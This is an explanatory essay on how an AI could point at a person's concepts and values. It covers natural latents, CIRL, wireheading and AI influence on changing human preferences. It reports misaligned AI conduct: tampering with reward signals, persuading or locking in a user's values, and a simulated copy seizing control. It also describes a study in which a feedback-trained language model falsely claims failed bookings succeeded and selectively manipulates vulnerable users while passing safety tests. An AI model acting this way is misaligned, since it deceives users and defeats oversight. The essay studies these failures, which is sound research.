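Wentworth suggests treating the AI's and Alice's world-models as languages and looking for a faithful translation between them. The AI would need a function g that takes the variables Y in its own model and returns values for the latent variables in Alice's. It could then use its own predictions to choose the action a with the highest E[u(g(Y)) | do(a)], where u is Alice's utility function. For depression, g might be a weighted count of the symptoms.

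Someone has to choose the weights, and no weighting can represent Alice's idea that her brother might still be depressed without any symptoms. Demski worries that an AI built to find the best translation would use it even when it is bad. He wants the AI to notice when no good translation exists and fail gracefully. Wentworth accepts that translation fails completely for ghosts, but he expects a solution to report an error in such cases, as the flower code does when the flower has rotted. He expects few errors in practice. How the AI should act after an error is a separate question, and he doesn't think it has an obviously correct answer.

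One critic of *The Pointers Problem* thought ordinary language would be enough to translate between a person's concepts and an AI's, because a highly capable AI will understand English. Another doubted this, because an AI might use the words "fusion power generator" for a concept that covers only what matters for producing power efficiently, while a person's concept also includes some assumptions about safety. Physicists have likewise kept the word "gravity" while their theories of it changed.

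*The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) compares the AI's position to answering questions from someone whose picture of the world is inaccurate. The AI can keep translating its answers into the person's terms, or redirect her questions towards things that exist. If it redirects them without first explaining a good deal, she probably won't see how the new answers relate to her questions.

### Natural latents

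Some concepts come with a guarantee that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove this for two agents who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Let Alice be one agent and the AI the other. Alice's latent variable Λ is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ). For someone who already knows Λ, seeing X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
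- Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε. H is entropy, the uncertainty that remains, measured in bits. When ε is small, either part alone is nearly enough to determine Λ.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a good example. Anyone can estimate it accurately from either of two separate portions of the gas. Once they know the temperature, learning how the molecules move in one portion gives them practically no further information about how the molecules move in the other.

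According to the main theorem, if Λ is natural, it is a function of any latent variable that the AI could use to explain the connection between X₁ and X₂. The AI's variable must account for everything the two parts have in common. This includes Λ, since Λ can be determined from either part alone.

The converse of the theorem also holds, so no other latent variables have this guarantee. The AI might use no concepts at all and take the raw data X₁ as its latent variable, which trivially satisfies mediation. Alice can be certain of a translation in that case only if her Λ is a function of X₁. By the same argument, Λ must also be a function of X₂. These two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

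Small errors do little harm. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails was more common, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two results nearly always agree. Given the second batch, the remaining uncertainty about the first result averages 0.058 bits, mostly from coins that are close to fair. The theorem then implies that someone who knows the exact bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the result. An AI that represents each coin by its exact bias could therefore serve a person who only distinguishes coins that favour heads from coins that favour tails.

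Pain fits the conditions less well. Let X₁ be the brother's face and X₂ what he says when Alice asks how he feels. Redundancy requires each of these to reveal his pain by itself, and if he is stoical, neither does. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee in the situation where Alice most needs the AI to understand what she means by pain. The AI might find a better pair of variables, such as activity in two parts of his nervous system, but Alice makes no predictions about those, and the theorem requires her predictions to agree with the AI's.

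An AI that is much better than Alice at predicting the world will disagree with her about many other things, and the theorem covers only what they agree on. The theorem also shows that a translation exists but does not provide one. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

They also use a looser definition, which they call stochastic and which requires only that someone who has seen one part would learn nothing more about Λ from the other. The exact bias of a coin roughly satisfies this, although no number of flips determines it completely. Loose natural latents are easier to look for in data. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* presented a proof, later found to contain an invalid step, that wherever a loose one exists, a strict one exists too, with an error at most nine times as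 large.

In August 2026 Lorell published a new proof that he produced with the help of language models and checked by computer. Its factor was 1,771 instead of nine. With that factor, an error of 0.001 bits in the loose version allows an error of almost 1.8 bits in the strict one, which is more than the uncertainty of a coin flip. Others have since reduced the factor to 96, and numerical experiments suggest the true value is near two.

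### Do other minds share her concepts?

Natural latents belong to a larger research programme. *Abstractions are not Natural*, which criticizes the programme, says its central hypothesis is that some summaries of the world are so useful for prediction that a wide variety of minds should converge on them. Wentworth and Lorell offer some evidence for this. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have largely worked out the possible meanings before they hear it. Different neural networks also seem to develop similar internal representations. Critics reply that the networks all learn from photographs and text made by people, so the similarity may come from the training data rather than the world.

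Under the hypothesis, some minds can lack concepts that others have. People on a tropical island, for example, may never form a concept of snow. Defenders of the hypothesis claim that natural concepts are separated by gaps, with nothing arbitrarily close to "snow" that an AI could mistake for it. If that is true, Alice can point to a concept imprecisely and still pick out the right one.

An account of concepts that works for snow may not work for fairness. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes work on natural latents for using gases, coins, trees and dogs as examples and very rarely considering friendship, loyalty or goodness, although arguments about alignment are largely about concepts like these. It proposes a standard set of examples to work through slowly, starting with balls, oranges and a gas in a container, then moving to dogs in general and one dog called Fido, and ending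 with monogamy and consciousness.

Readers suggested further difficult cases. Chairs have little in common physically, and we group them together because one person can sit on them. A reader also asked whether someone who sets an ant trap is being dishonest. The ants carry poison home believing it is food, so the trap deceives them, but few people would call it a lie. The reader suspected that honesty applies only between agents who communicate as something like equals. If so, a very powerful AI might have the concept of honesty and not apply it to Alice.

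Another theory, by Sam Eisenstat, allows for many concepts at different levels. Demski's *Condensation* (2025) describes it as close to natural latents in its goals and methods. The theory attaches each latent variable to the set of observations it helps to explain, and scores a model by how little unnecessary information each set has to carry. For example, a good model of 36 points in four clusters, with the clusters in two groups, has variables for the centre of each group, the centre of each cluster and the shape the clusters share. Two models with perfect scores must agree on each concept once the broader concepts above it are included. Natural latents are the special case with a single undivided concept.

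This arrangement suits Alice's concepts better than a single variable would, because her brother's pain is part of his health and his health is part of his welfare. But a perfect score requires that a single observation determine every concept above it, and this requirement also fails when her brother hides his pain.

### Letting Alice judge the AI's models

Demski considers the problem from the point of view of the person who wants help. In one example, Alice meets a psychiatrist who has just won a Nobel prize for a theory of depression that has led to better treatments. Alice may well trust the psychiatrist's judgement of how depressed her brother is over her own, even though she doesn't understand the theory. Her brother's depression is still a hidden variable in her own model, but she believes the psychiatrist can estimate it better.

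An AI could earn the same kind of trust. Demski proposes that it pursue values using models that humans believe track what people care about. Alice has to believe that the AI's estimates correlate with her brother's actual depression. Correlation with her own estimates would be the wrong target, because the AI could achieve it by fooling her. The proposal doesn't require finding a function g, since Alice can judge whether the psychiatrist's methods are reliable without translating them into her own terms.

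Demski concludes that an AI needs to learn a person's utility function and also how that person forms beliefs and decides whom to trust. Even with a perfect copy of Alice's utility function, an AI could make plans that she had good reason to reject if it believed that the moon was made of blue cheese and she did not.

The proposal is only as good as those beliefs. Alice might trust a charlatan with impressive certificates, and she would find an AI much harder to assess than a psychiatrist. Demski answers that the AI should use the standards people would endorse on reflection, not the ones they happen to follow. That seems right, but the AI also has to find those standards in Alice's head. The proposal replaces many pointers, to pain, depression and so on, with a single pointer to how she thinks such questions should be settled. This is an improvement, but that pointer still has to be constructed.

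### Finding an agent inside a world-model

All of these approaches assume that the AI has already recognized Alice as someone with beliefs and goals. But her body is a physical system, and a complete description of its molecules wouldn't include her beliefs or goals. In episode 15 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2022), Wentworth says that biologists have this problem even with the bacterium *E. coli*. They describe it as collecting information, keeping an internal model of its surroundings and making decisions. But the models they build are simple dynamical systems with an occasional feedback loop, and biologists have no method for deriving the bacterium's goals from those dynamics.

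Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, the earlier scheme that Leake moved away from, tries to find the agent and her goal together. The AI considers a program running somewhere in the world and a possible utility function, and estimates how rarely a random policy would score as well on that function as the program does. If only one policy in a million would, the program gets about 20 bits. The AI then subtracts the description length of the utility function, so a goal that takes eight more bits to describe needs eight more bits of success to get the same score. To find its user, the AI looks for agents who could have prevented it from existing by acting differently.

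Alice qualifies because she could have decided not to switch the machine on. The engineers who built it also qualify, and perhaps her parents do too, so PreDCA needs a further step to classify the candidates. PreDCA also assumes that Alice's goal is simple enough to score well despite the penalty on length. If her values are about as complex as her mind, as Wyeth suspects, a shorter goal that explains most of her behaviour might score higher than the correct one.

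*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) relies on experiments to identify agents, which it defines as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Suppose someone rewires the heater in Alice's house so that it cools the rooms. The thermostat will still turn the heater on when the house gets cold, so it is not an agent, but Alice is one because she will notice and turn the heater off. The thermostat and its designers together also count as an agent, because the designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known about the heater.

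An investigator therefore has to decide whether to include the process that created a system, and which variables to examine. Given a suitable set of variables and the results of enough experiments, the method can be used to identify which variables are decisions and which are things the agent is trying to influence. If the set contains the brother's facial expression but not his pain, the method can at most show that Alice cares about his expression. An AI can run the experiments inside its world-model, without disturbing the real system, but the results will be no more accurate than the model.

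### Extracting the person from the world-model

In the hybrid from the discussion of Wyeth's plan, engineers extract a model of Alice from the AI's own world-model, so the hybrid uses a model but still raises these problems. If the extracted model also makes the decisions, the engineers need to point only at Alice, because her concepts of pain and depression come with her, as they would in a copy made by imitation.

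The proposer prefers this approach to pure imitation partly because recordings are incomplete. How Alice answers a letter depends on the letter and her state of mind, but the recording contains only the letter. Both change from day to day, and nobody knows how much extra data an imitation learner would need to make up for not having her state of mind. The AI's wider knowledge could supply some of what the recording leaves out. Engineers would also find it hard to keep a separate imitation of Alice up to date unless she wore sensors all the time.

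Another claimed advantage of the world-model is that it can better handle things Alice doesn't know. Suppose the AI infers that her brother is in severe pain and hiding it from her. The AI then needs to work out what she would want if she knew. An imitation of her can answer only if someone describes the situation in the kind of input it learned from. The world-model already connects Alice to her brother and everything else around her, so it seems more natural to change what she believes about him there and see what she decides.

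But the AI represents the brother's condition in its own terms, perhaps as activity in particular nerves, and a belief about those nerves would mean nothing to Alice. To give her the accurate belief, the AI has to translate the activity into "he is in pain", which is the translation that *The Pointers Problem* requires. So the extracted model can decide about situations Alice already understands without this translation, but it needs the translation for the questions where it was supposed to have an advantage.

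The proposer accepts that the hybrid is harder than imitation learning. The proposer expects it to need a solution to ontology identification, the task of finding what the parts of an AI's world-model refer to, and probably new algorithms for continual learning. Imitation learning can start without either, because Alice's recorded decisions already supply its training target. Wyeth compared the hybrid to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine starts out uncertain about a person's goals and learns them while working with her. The proposer saw the resemblance but thought the hybrid would depend less on a reward function and more on what becomes possible once ontology identification works.

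## Why might an AI pointed at a person serve the signal or change the person?

An AI that can pick out Alice and understands her concepts still has to learn what she wants from signals, such as her instructions, ratings and complaints. If its goal is slightly wrong, it can satisfy that goal by interfering with those signals, or by changing Alice until she sends better ones. In 2017 Demski separated these failures into an easy and a hard problem of wireheading.

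### The easy problem

The easy problem is that an agent might edit the box. It has no reason to do so if it judges possible futures with the function itself. In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) extended this solution to agents that don't yet know the right function.

Let h be a complete history of what an AI does and observes, and let P(h | a) be the probability of that history if the AI takes action a. Each of these agents picks the action with the highest total, summed over all histories:

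- A reward maximizer uses Σ P(h | a) R(h), where R(h) is the reward recorded in h.
- An observation-utility maximizer uses Σ P(h | a) U(h), where U is a fixed function that the engineers supplied.
- A value learner uses Σ P(h | a) Σ P(U | h) U(h). The inner sum runs over all the candidate functions, and P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right one, given everything in h.

Suppose Alice goes away for a month and leaves the AI to deal with her overgrown garden. She wants vegetables with probability 0.8 and a lawn with probability 0.2. The garden she wants is worth 10 points and anything else is worth 0. When she gets back, she will rate the result, and a reward box will record her rating. The AI could ring her and ask what she wants, which loses 1 point because it interrupts her holiday. It could also alter the box to record a 10 and leave the weeds. The engineers who built the observation-utility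 maximizer guessed that she wants vegetables and wrote that guess into U.

| Action | Reward maximizer | Observation-utility maximizer | Value learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant vegetables | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Lay a lawn | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Ask Alice, then do the work | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Alter the box | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Only the reward maximizer gains by altering the box. The other two agents score that action 0, because the garden would still be full of weeds and no function they consider gives weeds any points. But the observation-utility maximizer has no reason to ask Alice anything, and would plant vegetables even if she told it she wanted a lawn. The value learner asks her because her answer helps it learn which function is right.

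All three formulas depend on what the AI observes, so the AI can also raise its score by faking its observations. If U gives 10 points to any history in which the camera shows rows of beans, the AI can earn them by putting a photograph of beans in front of the lens. Demski proposes scoring the garden as it is in the AI's world-model, which also contains the photograph. This protects Alice only as far as the world-model is accurate, and no AI will have a perfect one.

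An agent might also rewrite its own goal. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues imagine a chess program that finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum. They prove that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless if and only if the agent foresees how a change would affect its later behaviour and judges the result by its current utility function.

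A value learner seems to break this rule. *value learners and wireheading* describes a drone that has to deliver a sandwich but doesn't know which of two places to take it to. By the drone's current utility function, neither place is better, so finding out has no benefit. To behave sensibly, the drone has to judge the plan by the function it will have afterwards. That function changes through inference from evidence rather than a physical edit, so this isn't wireheading in the usual sense. But the drone is safe only if it can't choose its evidence to get a function it prefers.

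### Steering the lesson

In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) uses an example from an Eddie Izzard sketch to show how a value learner can go wrong. An agent is unsure whether to value cakes or deaths, and gives each a probability of one half. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmer which is right. Each cake is worth 1 if cake is right, and each death is worth 1 if death is right.

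If the agent doesn't ask, its best option is to cause three deaths, worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it will do whichever turns out to be right, worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it should ask. But this reverses if the formula mistakenly judges the agent's later actions by its present uncertainty, instead of by what it will know when it acts. Baking a cake after hearing "cake" is then worth only 0.5, and causing three deaths after hearing "death" only 1.5. Asking is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1, so the agent prefers not to ask. Armstrong thinks this mistake is easy to make, and cites Dewey's paper as an example that mixes the two versions of the formula.

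The correct formula can fail too. Suppose the agent works out in advance that the programmer will say "cake". Asking now leads to one cake, worth 1, while not asking still leads to three deaths, worth 1.5 as long as nobody has told the agent otherwise, so it has a reason not to ask. If cakes were easier to produce than deaths, it would have the same incentive to get someone to say "cake", and might choose whom to ask, and when, to get that answer.

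Armstrong's proposed fix is a rule he calls conservation of expected ethics. No action should change the probability the agent expects to give any utility function, because an agent that can predict the answer should already believe it. The rule also has to hold given any fact the agent might learn, such as whether cake or death is harder to make. Suppose the agent can make three of one and only one of the other, and will find out which is harder before it acts. If it expects to hear that "the right option is the harder one", it loses by listening, even though cake and death remain equally likely to be right.

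### The hard problem

In the garden example, suppose the AI rings Alice and spends an hour persuading her that her weeds are a wildflower meadow. She comes home, admires them, gives them a 10 and means it. Nobody has touched the box, and her rating is real evidence of what she now wants.

This is the hard problem, and Dewey's value learner has it too. His formula leaves open how P(U | h) should change after the value learner spends an hour persuading her. If whatever she says at the end counts as the truth about her values, the value learner has as much reason to persuade her as the reward maximizer had to alter the box.

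### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

The best-known mathematical form of a pointer assumes that the hard problem is already solved. In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine watches someone and infers what reward function would explain her behaviour. If it simply adopted that function, it might watch Alice drink coffee every morning and learn to want coffee for itself. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), or CIRL, instead describes a game in which the robot's fixed aim is to get Alice what she values.

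Both players receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state of the world, a_H is Alice's action and a_R is the robot's. The parameter θ describes what Alice values. She knows θ and the robot doesn't, but both know the initial probability of each possible θ, and each sees the other's actions. Both therefore gain when the robot learns about θ, so Alice has an incentive to teach the robot.

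In one example, θ is how much the person, Alice, prefers paperclips to staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely at first. Alice goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.51. If Alice ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.02. The robot can infer only that θ is above one half, so it guesses 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If Alice makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02, but a robot that expects her to teach will infer that she has no strong preference and make 50 of each, worth 50. The pair therefore does best when Alice does slightly worse than she could alone. Inverse reinforcement learning misses this because it assumes that she acts as if nobody were watching.

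Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to a single-agent planning problem with a hidden variable. The robot needs to track only the current state and its beliefs about θ. The problem can still be very hard, but it is much easier than most problems in which two players know different things.

This result depends on several assumptions. θ stays fixed whatever Alice or the robot does, so the robot cannot succeed by changing Alice. She also knows θ exactly. And the best pair of strategies is defined as the best they could agree on before Alice learned θ, so the robot knows how to interpret her actions. If the robot expects Alice to be teaching it and she simply makes two paperclips, it mistakes her faint preference for a strong one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a real robot would face this coordination problem.

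Demski objects that CIRL solves part of the hard problem only if other problems are already solved. The robot needs goals about the world rather than its sensor readings, and either Alice has to be perfectly rational or the robot has to be able to separate out her irrationality. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues relaxed the rationality assumption and made larger games practical to solve. But their method depends on the human being fully informed, so Alice still has to know θ. CIRL also defines the robot's reward as Alice's. Engineers building such a robot would still have to make it care about θ, the task Wyeth finds so hard.

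### Which Alice should it serve?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that θ is fixed. In its model, θ is a person's whole cognitive state, including her beliefs and moods, and the AI's actions can change it. Someone then has to decide which θ to use to judge the results.

In one toy example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Before he is converted, Bob rates being shown them at −100. Once converted, he rates each further showing at +100. If the AI then leaves him alone, he returns to normal. Inaction counts as 0. If each showing is scored by Bob's rating at the time, n showings in a row total 100 × (n − 2). An AI that plans one step ahead therefore leaves him alone, but one that plans 365 steps ahead converts him for a total of 36,300.

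Carroll and colleagues call this objective real-time reward, and argue that recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over time come close to it. They also prove a general version for a person who can change only once. If her long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could be without the change, an AI with a long enough horizon will always change her.

A shorter horizon removes some of these incentives, because influence often takes time to produce a benefit. But it can also create others, so no horizon is safe for every kind of influence. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now but reduces the reader's trust later. A system that optimizes only for the next step will choose it, while one with a longer horizon may not.

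Demski suggests that the AI serve the person as she is at this moment, or was a fraction of a second ago. This differs from real-time reward because present Alice judges the whole future, including moments when she will have changed. Present Bob dislikes being shown conspiracy theories at any time, so the AI gains nothing by converting him. One reader of Demski's work described a planner that could do this by determining the person's values from the present state of the world before it considers any action, so that its plans could not alter the values it uses to compare them.

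The drawback is that the AI's goal keeps changing as Alice changes. Heinisch's *Universal agents and utility functions* compares agents whose utility functions change over time, and a reader supplied numbers that fit Alice's house. Suppose the AI can build an extension now, and will keep or sell the house in eighteen years. For Alice at forty, an extension is worth 10 if she keeps the house and −1 if she sells it. Without an extension, keeping the house is worth 0 and selling it is worth 1. For Alice at fifty-eight, an extension is worth −1 if she keeps the house and 10 if she sells it, since an extended house sells well. Her values for the house without an extension are the same as before.

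An AI that serves Alice at forty and doesn't expect her to change builds the extension. When she is older, she has it sell the house, and the outcome scores −1 by her values at forty. If the AI foresees the change, it doesn't build, and the outcome scores 1 by those same values. If it had planned for Alice at fifty-eight, it would have built the extension and sold the house, which scores 10 by her later values. An AI that serves Alice at forty and foresees the change also has a reason to prevent it, because it could reach 10 by her values at forty if she kept them. To prevent the change, it might discourage her from nursing her brother at home.

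Everitt and colleagues recommend this behaviour for an agent's own utility function. An agent that protects its goal from being overwritten is safer, but Alice has a right to change her mind. Demski says the AI would manipulate her only if doing so served the values she held at that moment. One reader objected that an AI as inconsistent as a person but far more capable can do more damage.

An AI that serves Alice as she was on the day she switched it on avoids this inconsistency, but Carroll and colleagues show that this can cause lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he switches his AI on, it keeps him one, and converts him again if he ever recovers. Retraining it on his latest opinions may not help, because the AI has kept them the same.

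A fixed goal doesn't even guarantee that the AI will leave the person's values alone. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes one. He then hates the life and rates it −10 at every step, but the AI keeps him a poet because it still judges his life by the younger Derek's values.

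Judging everything by the person's final opinion is riskier still, because her earlier opinions don't count. Under this rule, the AI does better by converting Bob even if it has only one step. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this objective, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

Another option is to judge the AI's actions by the values the person would have had without it. This rules out lock-in, but it also stops the AI from helping the person become wiser than they would have been on their own, and the AI could still push Derek into poetry. The most cautious option lets the AI act only if every version of the person it could bring about would prefer the result to inaction. Under this rule the AI can do nothing for Bob, because his two selves disagree completely.

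Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either rewards influence people may not want or is too cautious to be useful. The examples are small and deliberately awkward, so they show that an objective can fail, but not how often it would. But the analysis assumes that the AI knows exactly what each version of the person wants, so better knowledge of Alice would not remove the problem. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help friends and relatives who are changing, and do so in acceptable ways without any theory of how to do it.

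### A copy inside the deliberation

An AI isn't necessarily safer if its goal refers to what people would decide under ideal conditions, even though it can't talk to people who don't exist. Demski gives a counterexample in which an AI's goal is to do whatever an imaginary society would choose after long and careful deliberation. The AI can't simulate the society in full, so it reasons about what the society would probably decide.

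The imaginary society might work out that it is a thought experiment whose conclusions will guide a real AI. To decide well, it might then simulate the real world, including an exact copy of the AI. Suppose the copy could break out of the simulation and control the society's decisions.

The AI and its copy run the same program, so the copy decides whatever the AI decides. If the AI decides to seize control given the chance, the copy seizes control and has the society approve something trivial. This makes the AI's goal easy to satisfy without the AI changing anything in the real world. The same could happen under Christiano's definition if Alice, reflecting in her hypothetical environment, simulated the AI to see what it would do with her answer.

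Engineers could require that the society never build such copies, but Demski doesn't want an AI's safety to depend on what people happen to do. He would rather have the AI ignore how its choice influences its estimate of its goal, and consider only effects on the real world. This resembles causal decision theory, in which an agent counts only what its action causes. In evidential decision theory, the agent also counts what its action is evidence for, so the AI could count its copy's success in favor of its own action.

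### Ignoring influence

A similar remedy might work for a living person. Demski credits Armstrong with the idea of removing the manipulative pathways from the AI's model of the world before it plans. The AI then chooses its words as if they could not change Alice's values, so it has no incentive to change them. Armstrong also designed an "indifferent" agent, which pursues one goal until its programmers switch it to another, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the switch.

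Demski thinks removing the pathways is probably the best proposal he has seen, but he lists several problems with it. One is that somebody has to specify which pathways are manipulative. If the AI tells Alice about a new treatment for her brother and she changes her mind about his care, that is presumably fine, but the information reaches her over the same telephone as the speech about the meadow.

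If people are very easy to influence, they may have few values of their own for the AI to serve. In the extreme case, Alice adopts whatever values the AI suggests. Once the AI disregards its influence on her, its picture of her values is a mixture of all the values it might have suggested, weighted by how likely it thought it was to suggest each one.

The AI would also plan with a false model. Demski imagines Sally and Ben in the same room, equally easy to persuade, with an AI that must not manipulate Sally. The AI plans as if Sally could not be persuaded, so it may expect an announcement to convince Ben but not her. In fact the announcement convinces them both, so a plan that depends on their disagreeing makes no sense. An AI that ignores its influence on Alice has no motive to change her, but it may still change her without expecting to.

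### Does reward become the goal?

The agents discussed so far have had goals that someone wrote down. Engineers usually train modern systems instead, and can't inspect the resulting goal directly. Demski argues that feedback on a system's behaviour cannot rule out the mistake of treating the process that produces the feedback as the thing the feedback is about.

Suppose Alice rates 1,000 pieces of work and misjudges 20 of them. A system that always does what she really wants gets full marks for 980, while one that predicts her ratings and aims for those gets full marks for all 1,000. Training therefore favours the second system wherever the two differ. If Alice never made a mistake, the two would score the same, and training on her ratings still wouldn't favour the first. More ratings don't help, because nothing predicts the ratings better than the process that generates them.

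Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, replied that this treats a trained system as if it were choosing between theories about where reward comes from. In his view, reward strengthens whatever thinking led to the rewarded action, and is not itself what the system pursues. A system that came to care about Alice's garden before it knew anything about ratings would get good ratings by gardening. If it later learned how its training worked, training would do little to strengthen a new desire for ratings, because the system would already be getting good ones. Turner concludes that when engineers give rewards may matter more than what they reward.

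Demski disagreed, though with low confidence. As he understands large neural networks, something close to every hypothesis is present from the start, so the order of the evidence matters little. He thought this might be truer of language models than of systems trained by reinforcement learning. Turner answered that this argument seems to prove too much. He gave the example of a system that already values something else, discovers that it is in training, and switches off its own learning, so that later feedback can't change it.

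Turner and Demski both reject Dewey's claim that reinforcement learners pursue reward by definition, so the first column of the garden table describes one kind of agent that training might produce, not every system trained on rewards. They disagree about how likely training is to produce that kind of agent. Turner is confident that skilful training on human feedback can instil good values. Demski points out that engineers could train a system never to touch its reward circuitry and still forget to train it not to manipulate people. He would also give feedback on how a system reaches its answers, and have it treat all feedback as imperfect evidence of what people value.

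### Models trained on user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a language model learns from its users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. In each round it talked to simulated users, who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad feedback. Other language models played the users. The conversations began from 128,000 different prompts and fell into four groups:

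- In therapy-like chats, users described a harmful urge and approved of answers that supported it.
- In booking tasks, the booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see this.
- Users who asked for advice were undecided about trying something harmful.
- Users with political questions revealed their own opinions in the way they asked.

Before training, the model almost always behaved well, except in some of the advice conversations. Within a few rounds, it began to behave badly in all four groups, and it got worse as training went on. It encouraged harmful urges and agreed with extreme political views. When a booking failed, it often claimed the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In the advice conversations, it left out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead.

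The booking results are a clear case of serving the signal, since the user approves only because she doesn't know she has no ticket. The advice results are closer to the hard problem, because the model changed what the user did, and users who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. Williams and colleagues admit that this arrangement is unrealistic. The advice conversations lasted only two turns and the therapy chats only one, which supports the point that a short horizon does not remove the incentive to influence people.

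Real users are not all this easy to please, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Most users now had background descriptions that suggested independence, and they approved of sound advice. A minority seemed gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them from the context and give them that encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

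One would expect training on ratings to produce this. A model that encourages only the two users in 100 who approve of it keeps everyone's approval, whereas encouraging everyone would lose the approval of the other 98 and encouraging nobody would lose the approval of those two. Such a model also looks safe on average, so a test with typical users could miss the problem. In standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the manipulative models often scored no worse than the original model, and sometimes better.

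Two remedies had limited success. Mixing ordinary safety training into each round improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another language model to filter problematic conversations out of the training data worked somewhat better, but in some settings the model learned subtler manipulation that the filter missed.

These experiments show that the incentive exists and that a standard training method can teach a model to act on it. They don't show how common it is among real users, because every user was simulated and the researchers chose what the users would reward. Williams and colleagues argue that only a small fraction of real users would need to give feedback like this for their result to hold, which is plausible because people do reward flattery and can't see everything a chatbot does. They also predict that stronger training methods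 would make the manipulation more effective, but an experiment on one small model can't confirm that.

The researchers also gave the trained models a private scratchpad to see how they reasoned. If the models had made approval their goal, as Demski fears, the scratchpads might have been full of plans to win a thumbs-up. Some did contain reasoning that looked like deliberate manipulation, but more often the models argued that the harmful answer was good for the user, which Williams and colleagues call motivated reasoning. This fits Turner's view that reward shapes a system's habits without becoming its aim, though a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives it. Alice could still end up with an AI that manipulates her while describing this in its notes as help.

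## Do brains and language models already contain working pointers?

Nobody has shown how to make a machine care about Alice. But Alice came to care about her brother and want him to be free of pain, even though her genome holds no information about his face or about where in her brain the idea of him would form. If genes can lead to concern for a particular person, pointers may be easier to construct than Wyeth expects.

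Language models seem to offer another shortcut. A user can type "do what Alice would want", and a modern chatbot will make reasonable sense of it, even though its developers never defined "want".

### How a chick comes to follow one hen

Chicks, ducklings and goslings can walk soon after hatching and need to stay close to their mother, so they have to learn which animal she is. They do this by filial imprinting, which biologists have studied in detail, mostly in domestic chicks.

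Imprinting starts with a crude innate cue. Chicks that hatch in the dark and have never seen anything still approach some objects more readily than others. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (McCabe, 2019) describes experiments with a stuffed jungle fowl, the presumed ancestor of the chicken. Researchers took the model apart, presented the pieces in different arrangements, and traced the attraction to the head and neck, and later to the layout of the face. *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns* (Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato, 2005) reports that newly hatched chicks also preferred animal-like movement, even in animations made only of points of light.

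Next, the chick learns what the object in front of it looks like, through exposure alone, without food or any other reward. In experiments that McCabe (2026) reviews in *Filial Imprinting*, fifteen minutes with a rotating, illuminated red box produced a preference that lasted at least two days. An hour produced a preference that was about as strong but held up better when the chicks were exposed to a different object the next day. After four sessions of fifty minutes, chicks could tell one model hen from another with similar plumage.

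About fifteen minutes into imprinting, chicks briefly prefer something slightly new. In one experiment, they pressed a pedal to see a colour they had not been trained on, but after an hour they chose the familiar one. The brief preference for novelty may help a chick see its mother from several angles and learn that the views are all of the same bird.

The chick learns during a sensitive period in its first few days. This period seems to end partly because imprinting makes the chick avoid unfamiliar things, but hormones also play a part. Chicks four to six days old usually can't imprint any more, but *Suppressive Modulation of the Chick Forebrain Network for Imprinting by Thyroid Hormone* reports that an injection of thyroid hormone lets them imprint again within about half an hour.

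The innate cue and the learning depend on different mechanisms. If researchers remove a small region of the forebrain before training, chicks do not imprint on a coloured box, but they keep some of their attraction to a stuffed fowl. This is good evidence for the two-process theory, in which one system draws the chick towards things that resemble animals and another learns to recognise the particular one it finds.

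The genome therefore needs to supply a rough detector, a period for learning, and a drive to stay near whatever the chick has learned to recognize, but not a description of the hen. The rest of the information comes from the nest, where the first large moving thing is nearly always the mother.

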